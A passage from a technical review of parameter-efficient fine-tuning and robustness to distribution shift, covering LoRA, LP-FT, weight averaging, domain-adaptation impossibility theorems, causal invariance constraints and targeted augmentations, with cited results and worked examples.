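The hypothesis is that a model with mostly frozen weights cannot move far from what it learned in pre-training. "Frozen" is a little misleading for LoRA, because the update BA can change every entry of W₀. LoRA limits the rank of this update but not its magnitude.

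PEFT reduces the number of weights trained, which doesn't necessarily reduce the number of labels needed. *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning (PEFT)* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares more than ten PEFT methods on 19 image tasks with 1,000 labelled images each. LoRA averaged 76.5%, compared with 70.0% for full fine-tuning and 61.9% for training only the output layer. But in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024), a language model trained on computer code with LoRA needed 20 billion tokens to do about as well on a programming test as full fine-tuning did with 4 billion. PEFT seems to need fewer labels than full fine-tuning when labels are scarce, but more data when there is a lot to learn.

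### How fine-tuning distorts features

In the logistic regression example with cats by day and night, fine-tuning could not damage what the model had already learned about unfamiliar inputs. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) shows how fine-tuning can do this damage when it also updates the model's features.

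Suppose a small network scores how cat-like an animal is:

score = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Here x₁ measures the cat-like details visible by day and x₂ measures those visible at night. The weights b₁ and b₂ come from pre-training, and v is a new output layer. Suppose the correct score is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and pre-training has already set b₁ = b₂ = 1. The network then only needs to learn v = 2. All the training photographs show animals by day, so x₂ = 0.

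Linear probing trains only v. It learns v = 2 from the daytime photographs, which is also correct at night.

Full fine-tuning trains the output layer and the features together. If the untrained output layer starts at v = 0.5, the daytime scores are much too low, and the large error pushes up both v and b₁. The weight b₂ receives no gradient, because x₂ is always zero in training. With small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its initial value of −0.75, so training ends at v ≈ 1.29 and b₁ ≈ 1.55. Their product is 2, which makes the daytime scores correct. At night, the score for x₂ = 1 is 1.29 instead of 2, because v was fitted to the larger b₁ while b₂ stayed the same.

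Stopping early doesn't help in this example, because v never gets close to 2 during training. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that in two-layer linear networks, even with perfect pre-trained features, fine-tuning from a random output layer has some OOD error at every point in training, while linear probing has none.

Their remedy is LP-FT, which trains the output layer first and then the whole network. In the example, v would already be 2 when the second stage began, so there would be no error left to distort the features. Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on six ID datasets and ten OOD ones, mostly photographs, drawings and satellite images:

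| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning beat linear probing on only two of the ten OOD datasets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, both of which closely copy the ID data. Linear probing led by 24 points on DomainNet, where models learn from sketches and are tested on photographs and paintings. Excluding DomainNet reduces linear probing's average lead from 6.9 points to 5.0.

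The researchers also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features of one set of animal photographs. ID features moved by 0.0188 on average and OOD features by 0.0167. ID features moved more, as predicted, but OOD features moved almost as much, so in a real network they do not stay fixed as they do in the theory. LP-FT moved both by less than a tenth as much, and this reduction may matter more than the difference between ID and OOD movement.

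Linear probing is an extreme form of PEFT, so these results support the idea that freezing protects robustness. They support it less clearly for LoRA, because LoRA with a new output layer trains the features and that layer together, which can cause the same distortion. LP-FT is not always reliable, since its results on wildlife camera images and tissue slides varied with the amount of data.

### Robustness that appears and fades

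*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2022) measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. In pre-trained image models, effective robustness rose to a peak partway through fine-tuning, then drifted back towards the baseline. Models that started from random weights never rose significantly above the baseline. Larger models and larger pre-training sets gave higher peaks.

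Whether a model kept any effective robustness by the end of fine-tuning depended on the test set. One large model fine-tuned on ImageNet kept none on ImageNetV2 but some on ImageNet-R and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes.

The models' accuracy on both ID and OOD images rose while their effective robustness fell. A developer who stopped training at the peak of effective robustness would get a model with lower accuracy on both.

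Two other results count against simple versions of the freezing hypothesis. The rise and fall also occurred when the researchers froze everything except the last layer. They also mixed ImageNet pictures into a small network's CIFAR-10 training to stop it from forgetting ImageNet. Its ImageNet accuracy, initially 69%, fell to 39% without these pictures and to 63% with them, but adding them did not preserve any more effective robustness. The OOD test was CIFAR-10.1, a near copy of CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet knowledge the network kept may have been of little use there.

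### Averaging the old and new weights

WiSE-FT, which Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, introduced, accepts the changes that fine-tuning makes and then takes some of them back:

θ = (1 − α)θ_zero-shot + αθ_fine-tuned

Each weight in the final model is an average of its values before and after fine-tuning. This single model takes no more compute to run than the original or the fine-tuned model. The table shows results for a large CLIP model, with α = 0.5 for the averages. The OOD column is the mean over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older model misclassified.

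| Model | ImageNet | OOD average |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Output layer trained | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Fully fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Zero-shot averaged with output layer trained | 83.7% | 75.9% |
| Zero-shot averaged with fully fine-tuned | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Full fine-tuning reduced both CLIP's accuracy on OOD images and its effective robustness. Weight averaging more than recovered the lost accuracy, and the last model in the table beats both of the models it was averaged from on both measures.

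Weight averaging is easiest to explain when fine-tuning changes only the output layer. The model's scores are then linear in the weights that change, so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores. Suppose that for a sketch of a lemon, the zero-shot model scores "lemon" 4 points above "orange", while the fine-tuned model scores "orange" 1 point above "lemon". The averaged model scores "lemon" 1.5 points above "orange". Averaging keeps the strengths of both models if each is confident where it is right and less confident where it is wrong. Wortsman and colleagues found roughly this pattern, with the zero-shot model more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model more confident on ImageNet.

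With full fine-tuning, the scores are no longer linear in the weights, so the argument doesn't strictly apply. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually gives a model no better than guessing. But accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the weights of zero-shot CLIP and those of its fine-tuned copy, perhaps because fine-tuning started from the zero-shot weights. Wortsman and colleagues leave the full explanation open.

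On six further shifts, weight averaging raised OOD performance by 1.7 to 23.2 points over the fine-tuned model and lowered ID performance by at most 0.3 points. These shifts included satellite and wildlife images on which zero-shot CLIP started below 30%. However, the method needs a pre-trained model that is already useful on the task, and zero-shot CLIP was not useful on Camelyon17.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied averaging beyond images, to language models fine-tuned on mathematical reasoning. The aim was to keep the variety of answers that models lose during fine-tuning. The averaged models were more likely to solve a problem in at least one of several attempts, and they needed less data in later reinforcement learning. These results are encouraging for data efficiency, but they do not show higher accuracy under distribution shift.

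### LoRA learns less and forgets less

Much of the evidence about LoRA concerns forgetting, the loss of ability on other tasks. This evidence is only indirectly relevant to robustness to distribution shift, because a model fine-tuned on film reviews could forget school science and still classify reviews from a new website well.

Biderman and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics. They measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After training on programming questions, this average was 0.414 with full fine-tuning and 0.509 with LoRA at rank 64. On a programming test, models trained with LoRA solved 36% of problems at rank 16, 42% at rank 64 and 50% at rank 256, which matched full fine-tuning.

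Fine-tuning that changes a model less will also make it forget less, so it is more useful to compare models that have learned equally well. LoRA at rank 256 forgot less than full fine-tuning at similar accuracy on programming questions, but full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting on mathematics questions. Biderman and colleagues concluded that it was hard to say whether the two methods differ fundamentally.

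*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) is more favourable to LoRA, which forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both methods fitted the task equally well. Its advantage was therefore not just a result of learning less. With large learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also reports that plain LoRA loses substantial ability on earlier tasks. Adding a penalty on movement away from the original model reduced this loss by about four points, but made learning slower or weaker.

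#### Direct comparisons under distribution shift

For question answering, Awadalla and colleagues found PEFT neither clearly more nor clearly less robust than full fine-tuning. The results for CLIP are more positive for PEFT. Mai and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 100 ImageNet images per class and tested it on four other collections. The PEFT methods kept more of CLIP's OOD accuracy than full fine-tuning did. Averaging with the zero-shot weights improved both the PEFT and fully fine-tuned models, but it improved the fully fine-tuned model more, and that model then had the better combination of ID and OOD accuracy.

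More recently, Oh, Kang and Ryu (2026), in *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models*, trained only a small network added to the end of each of CLIP's two encoders. On ImageNet and its variants, this was competitive with full fine-tuning, LP-FT and WiSE-FT. The method also changes the training objective and gives the model information about how each image has been altered, so the result does not isolate the effect of freezing the encoders. In the same study, longer training reduced the ID accuracy of several existing methods and worsened their balance of ID and OOD accuracy.

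For language models, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ShadowPEFT*, compared three PEFT methods on Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters: LoRA, its variant DoRA, and their own method, which runs a small trainable network alongside the frozen one. They trained on one of three datasets, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), SQuAD (reading) or MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), and tested on the other two. The table gives the average score on the two test datasets.

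| Training data | LoRA | DoRA | ShadowPEFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 50.40 | 48.57 | 50.61 |
| SQuAD | 52.41 | 52.92 | 53.23 |
| MMLU | 76.57 | 75.18 | 76.64 |

For each training set, the methods differ by at most about two points, and ShadowPEFT leads LoRA by less than one. The choice of training data made far more difference. Models trained on GSM8K scored between 32 and 39 on SQuAD, while models trained on MMLU scored between 64 and 66. The original model had scored 68, though possibly with a different prompt. With GSM8K, training a number of weights equal to about 0.6% of the model's total was apparently enough to lose around half of its reading score. The comparison did not include full fine-tuning, so it cannot show whether PEFT limited the loss. The shifts are also between different tasks, which makes this closer to a test of forgetting than of robustness.

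### Low rank or high rank

If PEFT is robust because it limits the update, a stricter limit might be better. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* about groups on which a model fails, including groups where a spurious correlation does not hold. Their method, MARLA, starts with an ordinary trained classifier and some labelled examples held back from training. It gives more weight to examples where the classifier assigned a low probability to the correct label, and finds the k directions in feature space along which these examples vary most. It then learns a correction to the classifier's scores that can use only those directions.

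Without any group labels, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets and came within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. It beat ordinary training by 6.1 points on one set of hospital records and by 0.9 on another.

These results are good evidence for the whole method but weaker evidence for low rank. MARLA corrects only the output layer, so it does not test LoRA updates inside a network. The output layer of a two-class classifier has a rank of at most two under any method, so for a task like Waterbirds, the limit that matters is on the directions the correction can use, not on its rank. The extra weight on likely errors could also account for much of the improvement. A simulation in the paper supports the need for both parts, but a fuller test would compare the chosen directions with k random ones on all seven datasets.

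In *Towards Higher Effective Rank in Parameter-efficient Fine-tuning using Khatri–Rao Product*, Albert, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue instead for updates with a high effective rank, which spread their changes more evenly over many directions. They suspect that a low-rank update concentrates on the few patterns that dominate the in-distribution data. Their method, KRAdapter, trains about as many weights as LoRA at rank 16 to 32 but combines them into an update with a high effective rank. Biderman and colleagues had also found that full fine-tuning produces updates with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA update.

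The table shows their results for three sizes of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet. "Update size" is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes), averaged over the attention layers.

| CLIP model | Method | ImageNet | OOD average | Update size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LoRA | 72.9% | 58.2% | 4.1 |
| | KRAdapter | 72.5% | 59.9% | 2.3 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 75.5% | 58.9% | 0.8 |
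| ViT-L/14 | LoRA | 83.3% | 77.2% | 6.6 |
| | KRAdapter | 83.6% | 78.2% | 2.8 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 76.7% | 1.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | LoRA | 83.7% | 75.9% | 7.4 |
| | KRAdapter | 84.7% | 78.8% | 5.5 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 85.5% | 78.6% | 1.9 |

KRAdapter has the highest OOD accuracy at every model size, though it beats full fine-tuning by only 0.2 points on the largest model. Its updates are also smaller than LoRA's, so its advantage over LoRA could come from higher rank, smaller updates, or both. High rank alone is not enough, since RandLoRA, which also produces full-rank updates, has lower OOD accuracy than LoRA on the two larger models. Albert and colleagues attribute such failures to a low effective rank.

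They also fine-tuned language models on multiple-choice questions and tested them on questions with two possible answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, OOD accuracy was 55.6% with LoRA and 64.7% with KRAdapter. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was 59.8% with LoRA and 70.8% with KRAdapter. But DoRA, which learns low-rank updates like LoRA, reached 70.6%, a result that is hard to explain by rank. Before fine-tuning, Qwen scored only 21.3%, far below chance, so part of the gain from fine-tuning must come from learning to answer in the expected form.

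The two arguments about rank conflict less than they seem to, because the methods address different problems. MARLA limits a correction for groups already present in the training data, while KRAdapter changes the network's features and is applied to new kinds of images. A low-rank update could suit MARLA's problem and a high-rank update KRAdapter's.

### PEFT itself or a smaller change

LoRA's apparent advantage over full fine-tuning could come from training few weights, or just from staying closer to the pre-trained model. Some evidence suggests that distance matters. Averaging the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights equally (α = 0.5) halves the distance from the pre-trained model, and the averaged model was more robust than the fine-tuned one in most tests. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, studied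 a simplified transformer and found signs that forgetting depends on whether the size of a low-rank update crosses a threshold. This would fit the finding that LoRA loses its advantage at large learning rates.

Distance is only part of the explanation. Wortsman and colleagues tried a penalty, λ‖θ − θ_zero-shot‖², that keeps the weights close to their starting point during training, but no penalty strength matched the best results of averaging. In Albert and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning made by far the smallest updates but did not have the highest OOD accuracy. The reported norms may understate those updates, though, because they cover only the attention layers, and full fine-tuning may also have changed other weights.

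Mai and colleagues' comparison with averaging is the closest thing to a fair test, because averaging moves the weights from both methods part of the way back toward their pretrained values. The advantage of PEFT then disappeared. Current evidence suggests that PEFT is an efficient way to avoid careless full fine-tuning, but there is little sign that training fewer weights in itself makes a model more robust. Robustness seems to depend on where the weights move as well as how far.

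Several controls would help to settle this:

- **Equal distance.** Researchers could scale each method's update ΔW to get W₀ + cΔW, vary c, and compare OOD accuracy at the same ID accuracy and the same distance from W₀. If LoRA still did better, distance could not be the reason.
- **Equal size, different rank.** They could cut a full fine-tuning update down to rank 8 and scale it back to its original size. A gain in OOD accuracy would then point to low rank.
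- **The same output layer.** Every method should start from the same trained or zero-shot output layer, so that a random one does not distort the features in some runs and not in others.
- **Distance in behaviour.** A small change to an important weight can alter a model more than a large change elsewhere. It would help to measure how much the model's outputs change on broad data, not only how far its weights move.

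The learning rate also needs careful tuning for each method. In one of Wortsman and colleagues' comparisons, two learning rates a factor of ten apart gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but OOD accuracy differed by as much as 8 points. A gap of that size could easily be mistaken for a benefit of LoRA, and a developer with only ID data would not see it.

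## Why one method may not suit every shift

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on photographs sorted into two folders. Every photograph in folder 1 shows a cow on grass, and every one in folder 2 shows a camel on sand. The animal's shape and the background each predict the folder perfectly, so two rules fit the training data equally well.

Later, the classifier has to sort photographs in which some cows stand on sand and some camels on grass. If the folders were meant for animals, only the shape matters, and a cow on sand belongs in folder 1. If they were meant for habitats, only the background matters, and the same photograph belongs in folder 2. The table gives accuracy when shape and background disagree in 40% of the new photographs.

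| Rule | Shape decides | Background decides | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by shape | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Sort by background | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Guess when they disagree | 80% | 80% | 80% |

When a photograph's correct label differs between the two futures, a fixed rule is right in exactly one of them, so its average accuracy over both is 50%. A model that learned its rule from four photographs does no better on these photographs than one that needed 4,000, and more photographs of cows on grass would help neither.

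But the two futures need not be equally likely. If shape decides with probability q, sorting by shape gets an expected share q of the disputed photographs right, so at q = 0.9 it is clearly the better rule. Much of the disagreement about general-purpose methods is about whether there is good reason to think q differs from one half.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) gives the best-known general result of this kind. Its main assumptions are that every way of labelling the inputs is equally likely and that a learner is scored by its accuracy on inputs outside its training set. With two possible labels, every learner then has an expected accuracy of 50%.

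Suppose three inputs are missing from the training set, and each can have one of two labels. There are eight ways to label them, all compatible with the training data. Whatever a learner predicts, one of the eight makes all three predictions right, three make two right, three make one right, and one makes none right. The average is 1.5 correct predictions out of 3.

Under Wolpert's assumptions, cross-validation, which chooses the algorithm that does best on held-back data, performs the same on average as "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the one that does worst.

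The choice of score matters too. Wolpert shows that some algorithms do better than others on average under squared error. For example, if a label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, always predicting 0.5 gives an expected squared error of 0.25, while predicting either 0 or 1 gives 0.5.

The theorem is about learning problems in general, but *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that for any given training set, there is also some new distribution on which learning from that set makes predictions worse. Suppose the label is "cow" with probability 0.9 for some kind of input in the training data, and with probability 0.1 in the new data. A model that has learned nothing and predicts 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69 on both. A model that has learned the correct 0.9 has a loss of 0.33 on the training distribution and 2.08 on the new one. A model can only rule out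 this harm by not learning, so any useful theory has to restrict which shifts it considers.

### Bounds on error in a new domain

One way to restrict the shifts is to require that the new data resemble the old. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for classifiers with two labels:

OOD error ≤ ID error + d/2 + λ

Here d measures how much the ID and OOD inputs differ, based on how often pairs of the classifiers under consideration disagree on them. Each pair has one rate of disagreement on ID inputs and another on OOD inputs, and d is twice the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. The term λ is the lowest total error, ID plus OOD, that any single classifier can achieve. The full bound also has a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the developer collects more unlabelled inputs.

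In the folder example, the shape and background classifiers agree on every training photograph but disagree on 40% of the new ones, so d/2 = 0.4. In either future, one of the two classifiers makes no errors, so λ = 0. A classifier with no ID error could therefore get up to 40% of the new photographs wrong, and the background classifier does get 40% wrong if shape determines the labels. But the bound is the same in both futures, so it cannot help the developer choose between the classifiers.

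Data efficiency mainly affects the first term, since it lets a model reach a low ID error with fewer labels. Pre-training could also reduce d by providing features in which old and new inputs look alike, but the bound doesn't guarantee this.

The developer can estimate d without new labels by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, but estimating λ requires labels from the new source. If somebody swapped the folder numbers, d would be 0 because the inputs would look the same, but λ would be 1 because every rule that sorted the old photographs correctly would sort identical new ones wrongly. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues expect λ to be small in many language tasks because properties such as sentiment are largely stable across kinds of text.

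#### What unlabelled data cannot settle

A cleverer algorithm might do better by studying unlabelled inputs from the new source. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined this possibility under three assumptions:

- **Covariate shift:** the rule from input to label stays the same.
- **Similar inputs:** d is small.
- **A shared rule:** λ is small, so some classifier works well on both sources.

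They proved that, with covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed without labels from the new source.

The folder example shows what can go wrong when the training data has no inputs similar to the new ones. In each possible future, a single rule fits both the training photographs and the new ones, and no photograph changes its label. The developer could learn from unlabelled photographs that cows on sand will appear, but not which folder they belong in.

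Ben-David, Luu and colleagues use points on a line to illustrate the case without a shared rule. Suppose twelve evenly spaced points are numbered 0 to 11. The training data are the odd points, all labelled "no", and the new data are the even points, all labelled "yes". Covariate shift holds because no point has two labels. The two sets alternate along the line, and adding more points makes d as small as one likes. If the classifier must answer "yes" below some threshold and "no" above it, any threshold that fits the training data gets at least five of the six new points wrong.

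A common remedy for covariate shift is to give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new inputs. The same paper describes pairs of tasks that a developer could not tell apart from the available data, where this reweighting greatly improves results on one task and makes them much worse on the other.

Stronger assumptions do not always make the problem manageable. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that the number of examples an algorithm needs can still grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But it also describes settings in which most of these can be unlabelled examples from the new source, which are often easy to collect.

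All of these are worst-case results. Labels that alternate along a line are useful for proving that a guarantee is impossible, but there is little reason to expect them in datasets of medical slides or film reviews.

### When the right constraint depends on cause and effect

Training data alone generally can't show a developer which features will stay reliable. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) explains that cause and effect are properties of the process that produces the data, and different processes can produce the same distribution of inputs and labels. Even an infinite training set would therefore lack the necessary information, though knowledge of the task can sometimes supply it.

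Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, studied what a developer should do with such knowledge. Suppose a model f predicts a label Y from a text X, and its predictions should not change when some attribute Z of the text changes. The developer cannot observe the same review with a different Z, but can require the predictions to follow a statistical pattern that a model ignoring Z would produce. There are two main candidates:

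- f(X) is independent of Z, so predictions have the same distribution for every value of Z.
- f(X) is independent of Z given Y, so predictions have the same distribution for every value of Z among examples with the same label.

The correct choice depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Veitch and colleagues give an example of each, but the numbers below are illustrative and not from their paper.

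**The text causes the label.** A model predicts whether readers will vote a product review helpful, and it should ignore whether the review is favourable. Readers vote after reading, so the text affects the votes. Favourable reviews and helpful votes also have a common cause, because book buyers tend to write kinder reviews and vote more generously. Suppose half of the favourable reviews and half of the unfavourable ones are detailed. Readers find 90% of detailed favourable reviews helpful, 70% of detailed unfavourable ones, 50% of brief favourable ones and 30% of brief unfavourable ones. A model that ignores sentiment might predict "helpful" for the detailed reviews and no others.

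When a model predicts from a film review whether the reviewer liked the film, the label causes the text, because the reviewer's opinion affects what they write. The model should ignore the film's genre. Suppose 80% of romantic comedy reviews are positive, compared with 40% of horror reviews. A model that ignores genre might recognise 90% of positive reviews in both genres and mistake 10% of negative ones for positive.

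The table shows how often each model predicts "helpful" or "positive".

| | Helpful votes: favourable / unfavourable reviews | Film opinions: romantic comedies / horror films |
|---|---|---|
| Among all reviews | 50% / 50% | 74% / 42% |
| Among reviews that really are helpful or positive | 64% / 70% | 90% / 90% |

Both models ignore what they should, but the helpfulness model satisfies only the first constraint and the film model only the second. The helpfulness model fails the second because a short review that readers still found helpful was probably about a book, and therefore probably favourable, so length and sentiment are linked among helpful reviews. Forcing the film model to meet the first by labelling equally many reviews positive in both genres would make it misclassify reviews in at least one of them.

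Veitch and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning BERT on Amazon reviews with a penalty for violating one constraint or the other. The two tasks were to predict a review's helpfulness and to predict whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, which affects what people write. In training, the label agreed with the review's sentiment 30% of the time. When the label and sentiment agreed 80% of the time in the test data, an ordinary helpfulness model did worse than chance. On both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal direction gave the best OOD accuracy, though it lowered ID accuracy somewhat. On the clothing task, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped positive and negative adjectives, although it was meant to make the model less sensitive to them.

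A similar result appeared on MultiNLI, where words such as "not" are a misleading sign of contradiction. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses to fit a given label, so the label causes the text. The second constraint greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing group, while the first did no better than ordinary training.

#### Four kinds of relationship

In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) considered more ways a misleading attribute, such as lighting or background, can relate to the label. Their main analysis assumes that the relevant features cause the label.

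| Relationship between attribute and label | Independence overall | Independence given the label |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Correct | Correct |
| The label causes the attribute | Wrong | Correct |
| They share a common cause | Correct | Wrong |
| Selection of the data links them | Wrong | Correct |

Neither column is correct for all four relationships, and Kaur and colleagues prove that no other single independence constraint is either. Any algorithm that relies on a single constraint will therefore fail on some dataset. This could help explain why specialised algorithms in DomainBed had no consistent advantage over ordinary training. A developer can sometimes infer the relationship from data under special conditions, but in general has to supply it.

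The result depends on the assumed causal direction between label and features. When the label causes the features, one of the constraints the paper lists as valid is correct for all four relationships. It requires independence within each combination of label and data source. A developer who knows that the label causes the features would not need to know how the attribute relates to the label.

Their experiments also suggest that a wrong constraint can still improve accuracy. In one, models identified toys in photographs whose lighting was strongly correlated with the type of toy in the training data but not in the test data. Accuracy was 65.5% with ordinary training, 72.7%, 76.2% and 79.7% with three incorrect constraints, and 85.4% with the correct one. However, one of the incorrect constraints pushed accuracy below 40% when the researchers increased the weight of the penalty. The researchers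 also chose settings using validation data that resembled the test data, which a developer facing an unknown shift would not have.

The theorem applies to algorithms that look for robust features by imposing one fixed constraint. Larger models, broader pre-training and prompting do not work this way. A model that already relies on the toy's shape will satisfy whatever constraints shape satisfies on each dataset, even if nobody specifies them. The paper's title therefore overstates its theorem, which does not show that a general-purpose method has to fail.

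### Real shifts are not arbitrary

The main reply to these theorems is that labels and shifts in the real world are not random. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue this best for learning problems in general, in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*.

Goldblum and colleagues measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A long string of identical labels has low complexity because a short program can print it. Among all strings of n bits, the share that can be compressed by at least k bits is at most 2^(1−k), so no more than about one string in 500 can be compressed by ten bits or more. Wolpert's assumption that all labellings are equally likely therefore gives almost all the weight to noise, from which nobody could learn. In contrast, Goldblum and colleagues used trained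 neural networks to compress the real labels of many image and tabular datasets, often to far below their original size.

They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns even outside the tasks they were designed for. Image networks could learn from tabular data, such as airline delays, that the researchers had rearranged as pictures. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to more complex number sequences, and this bias was stronger in larger versions. Untrained language models with random weights had a similar bias.

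If real problems and neural networks share this preference, one learner can do well on many problems. Goldblum and colleagues argue that even the choice of model does not need a human expert. If someone compared 100 million models on 20,000 validation examples, the winner's validation error would be within 3.4 percentage points of its test error with a probability above 99%.

This calculation assumes that the validation and test examples come from the same distribution. In the folder example, both rules would score 100% on the validation photographs, however many there were. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish the learning problems in their argument from failures on OOD test samples. Their reply therefore applies to distribution shift only if shifts also have a common structure and a general preference can match it.

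Some evidence supports that claim. Miller and colleagues found that OOD accuracy closely follows ID accuracy on many natural shifts, and Jeon, Choi and colleagues found that methods which help with one kind of shift tend to help with others. Neither pattern would be likely if shifts changed labels arbitrarily. People also choose most labels for human purposes. Somebody who collects photographs of cows and camels usually cares about the animals, so q is probably well above one half. A model pre-trained on human language and captions could learn this preference without anyone specifying it for the task.

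A preference for simplicity may not be enough. Green and yellow backgrounds may be easier to tell apart than the shapes of cows and camels, and a chest tube may be easier to find in an X-ray than a collapsed lung. In such cases, the simplest rule that fits the training data fails under distribution shift. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, found that ordinary training can fail even when the reliable features are easy to use. They trained linear classifiers to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and added a feature that represented background colour. The digit features were enough to classify every training image correctly. But as colour became a better predictor of the label in training, the classifiers did worse on test images where that relationship was reversed.

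A human-like preference would help more in these examples, but it can also be wrong for a particular task. A wildlife charity mapping habitats needs information from the background, so a model that relies strongly on the animals would give it misleading results.

The no-free-lunch theorem is also a poor argument for any particular kind of model. *Epistemic Compression* (Lukas, 2026) uses it to recommend simple models where conditions change over time, as in medicine and finance. An index based on this idea matched the kind of model that did better in 13 of the 15 fields in an exploratory review. But Lukas mostly judges models in changing conditions by how little their performance drops. In one example, a neural network that predicted deaths in intensive care fell from an AUC of 0.954 on its training data to 0.740 in its worst later period. The simple model that Lukas prefers stayed between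 0.716 and 0.739, so even the network's lowest AUC was slightly higher.

### Guarantees and assumptions

The theorems show that training data alone cannot guarantee robustness, even with a task-specific method. A developer who trains a model to ignore the background assumes that the photographs are sorted by shape, and is wrong if the folders turn out to be for habitats. A task-specific choice has an advantage when the developer knows something about the folders that the photographs do not show.

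Guarantees become possible again under suitable assumptions. In *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) divide the factors that produce an image into core factors, which determine the label, and other factors, such as background. They assume that these factors always produce images in the same way, and that the core factors always determine labels in the same way. A model then generalises optimally to a new source if its predictions depend only on the core factors, it has the lowest possible ID loss, and every core factor in the new data also occurs in the training data. Because of the last condition, the guarantee does not cover kinds of animal missing from the training photographs. The theorem also takes as given which factors are core, but in the folder example that is what needs to be determined.

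A few labels from the new source can supply information missing from the training data. The impossibility theorems assume that the developer has no such labels. If shape and background are the only two candidate features and the labels are reliable, one labelled photograph of a cow on sand is enough to choose between them.

Without such labels, a general-purpose method could still work on the shifts that actually occur if its preference were right for most of them, and no theorem here rules that out. Zero-shot CLIP's poor results on Camelyon17 show that one such method fails on one real shift, but experiments would have to show whether a better one would succeed.

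## What task-specific design does and what it costs

A developer who knows that the cow and camel folders are for animals still has to get that knowledge into the model. They can alter the training images, retrain only part of the network, give rare groups more weight, or change how the model combines the parts of its input. Each option requires different information about the shift, and some require data the developer may not have.

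### Altering the features that will vary

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as flipped or cropped photographs. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) designed augmentations for specific shifts. They observed that some differences between sources are useful. The position of a tree in a wildlife photograph doesn't help identify animals at another camera, but a savanna background makes an elephant more likely at any camera. A targeted augmentation randomises details like the tree and preserves the habitat.

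The table gives accuracy for Camelyon17 and macro F1 for the other two tasks, measured on sources outside the training set. The "best other method" comes from a group that includes standard augmentations and algorithms designed to ignore every difference between sources.

| Task | What the designers knew | Augmentation | Best other method | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Background details vary by camera, but habitat helps to predict the species | Paste the animal onto a background from a camera that has recorded the same species | 33.3 | 36.5 |
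| Camelyon17 | Stain colour varies by hospital, but the shapes of cells matter | Randomly vary the colours of the two stains | 75.3 | 90.5 |
| BirdCalls (naming birds in sound recordings) | Noise and volume vary by microphone, but background sounds such as insects indicate the region | Paste the call into a recording from the same region and vary the volume | 31.8 | 37.8 |

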